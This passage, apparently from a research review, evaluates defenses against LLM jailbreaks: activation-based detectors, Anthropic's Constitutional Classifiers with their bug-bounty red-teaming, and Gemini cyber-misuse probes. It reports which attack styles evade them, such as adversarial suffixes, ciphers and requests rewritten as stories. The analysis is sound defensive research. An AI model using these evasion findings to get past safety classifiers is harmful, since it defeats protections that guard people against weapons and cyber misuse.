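Tehabsim and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the twelve attack sets, which other researchers had released. Its prompts had different suffixes but all contained the same request, so a test on 500 of them covered only one example of harm. If a detector missed them all, the cause could be the attack or something peculiar to that request.

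This was why they assembled the 850 different requests that showed that the suffix caused the problem on Llama-3. For all four models, the table gives the percentage caught by the detector that compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with known examples.

| Model | One repeated request | 850 requests with suffixes | 850 requests without suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 93.5 |
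| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 96.9 |
| Mistral | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Vicuna | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

Detection barely changed, so the repeated request hadn't caused the original result. The suffix caused the failure on Llama-2 as well as Llama-3. On Vicuna, the detector missed most of the plain requests too, which the original attack set couldn't have revealed. With varied requests, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.851 on Llama-3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 on Vicuna, so the repeated request had also made it look better at ranking prompts.

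A large attack set can therefore contain few distinct harmful requests. Researchers should report the number of distinct requests as well as the number of prompts, especially if they want to show that a defense recognizes the requests themselves.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented defenses built for a deployed chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier checks the user's input and another the model's output. A written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a "constitution", defines harm. A language model generated example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers created more by translating and paraphrasing these examples and adding jailbreak wrappers.

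They first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain, and offered up to $15,000 for one. The participants knew how the system was built. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so broad refusal could explain much of the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks.

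A later version, limited to chemical weapons, blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Together, these results are good evidence that it did not block the attacks by refusing broadly.

The evidence that the classifiers recognized the harm itself is weaker. All the jailbreak attempts in this test targeted the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues instructed the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden content. A classifier that blocks a new cipher for this reason hasn't recognized the harm inside it. They also suggest that the output classifier did better on new attacks partly because some of those attacks damaged the model's answers and made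 them look suspicious.

Harmless chemistry questions show how much the classifiers depended on the subject:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Real conversations on all subjects | 0.38% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Real conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

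The classifiers allowed nearly all the MMLU questions, so they weren't simply detecting chemistry, but technical chemistry alone was often enough to trigger them. Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to limited understanding of difficult material, and larger classifiers did generally make fewer of them when they were equally good at catching attacks. Some extra caution about advanced chemistry may be acceptable to a developer guarding against chemical weapons. But a low false positive rate on general traffic can hide a high one on the subjects closest to the harm.

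### The second generation

Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty program had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's implementation of that generation with three newer systems, which all read each response together with its prompt. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

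| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

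The last system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but its vulnerability rate may overstate its advantage over the others. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the test questions and rewards between systems. Experts using automated tools and substantial effort later broke the two-classifier system, which had no universal jailbreak within the program.

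To measure refusals, the researchers ran the last system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month. It flagged 0.05% of queries, including any correct alarms, so it flagged at most 1 query in 2,000 by mistake. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points, but their own implementation of the first generation refused only 0.073% of queries, so the new design can't account for most of the difference.

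Such a low flag rate almost rules out broad refusal as an explanation for the system's robustness. It is weaker evidence against reliance on a request's subject, because questions about advanced chemistry or biology are probably a small part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, tested alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

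### Harm in a few chosen domains

These classifiers did not learn harmfulness in general. The chemical-weapons version was meant to detect only chemical weapons, so its training data labeled requests about building bombs, counterfeiting money and planning a school shooting as harmless, and a perfect classifier for this task would let all of them through.

Classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built from a model with general safety training did worse than those built from a model without it. They suggest that general training may teach a broader sense of harm, in which all discussion of explosives is harmful, while their constitution prohibits only some of it. Leaving out the synthetic examples of permitted content also made the classifiers much less robust. Without these examples, a classifier can't learn the boundary between permitted and harmful content, so the developer has to set a stricter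 threshold for flagging content to avoid false alarms.

Other companies have also worked on one domain at a time. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a detector for cyber misuse alone on more than a million labeled passages. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe research on cyber misuse that informed the probes Google deployed. When they set thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

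The probe they selected missed 8.6% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks, but only 2.4% when they put those requests in published jailbreak wrappers it hadn't trained on. If the probe responded only to the request, a wrapper shouldn't have made the request easier to detect. The wrappers themselves may have looked suspicious, or the longer text may have given the probe more chances to flag the prompt, since it uses the highest score from any stretch of the text. The tests had no wrapped harmless requests to separate these explanations.

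When a language model instead rewrote attack requests as stories, the probe missed 42.5% of them. Kramár and colleagues had checked that these prompts still drew harmful answers, so the rewriting hadn't removed the harm.
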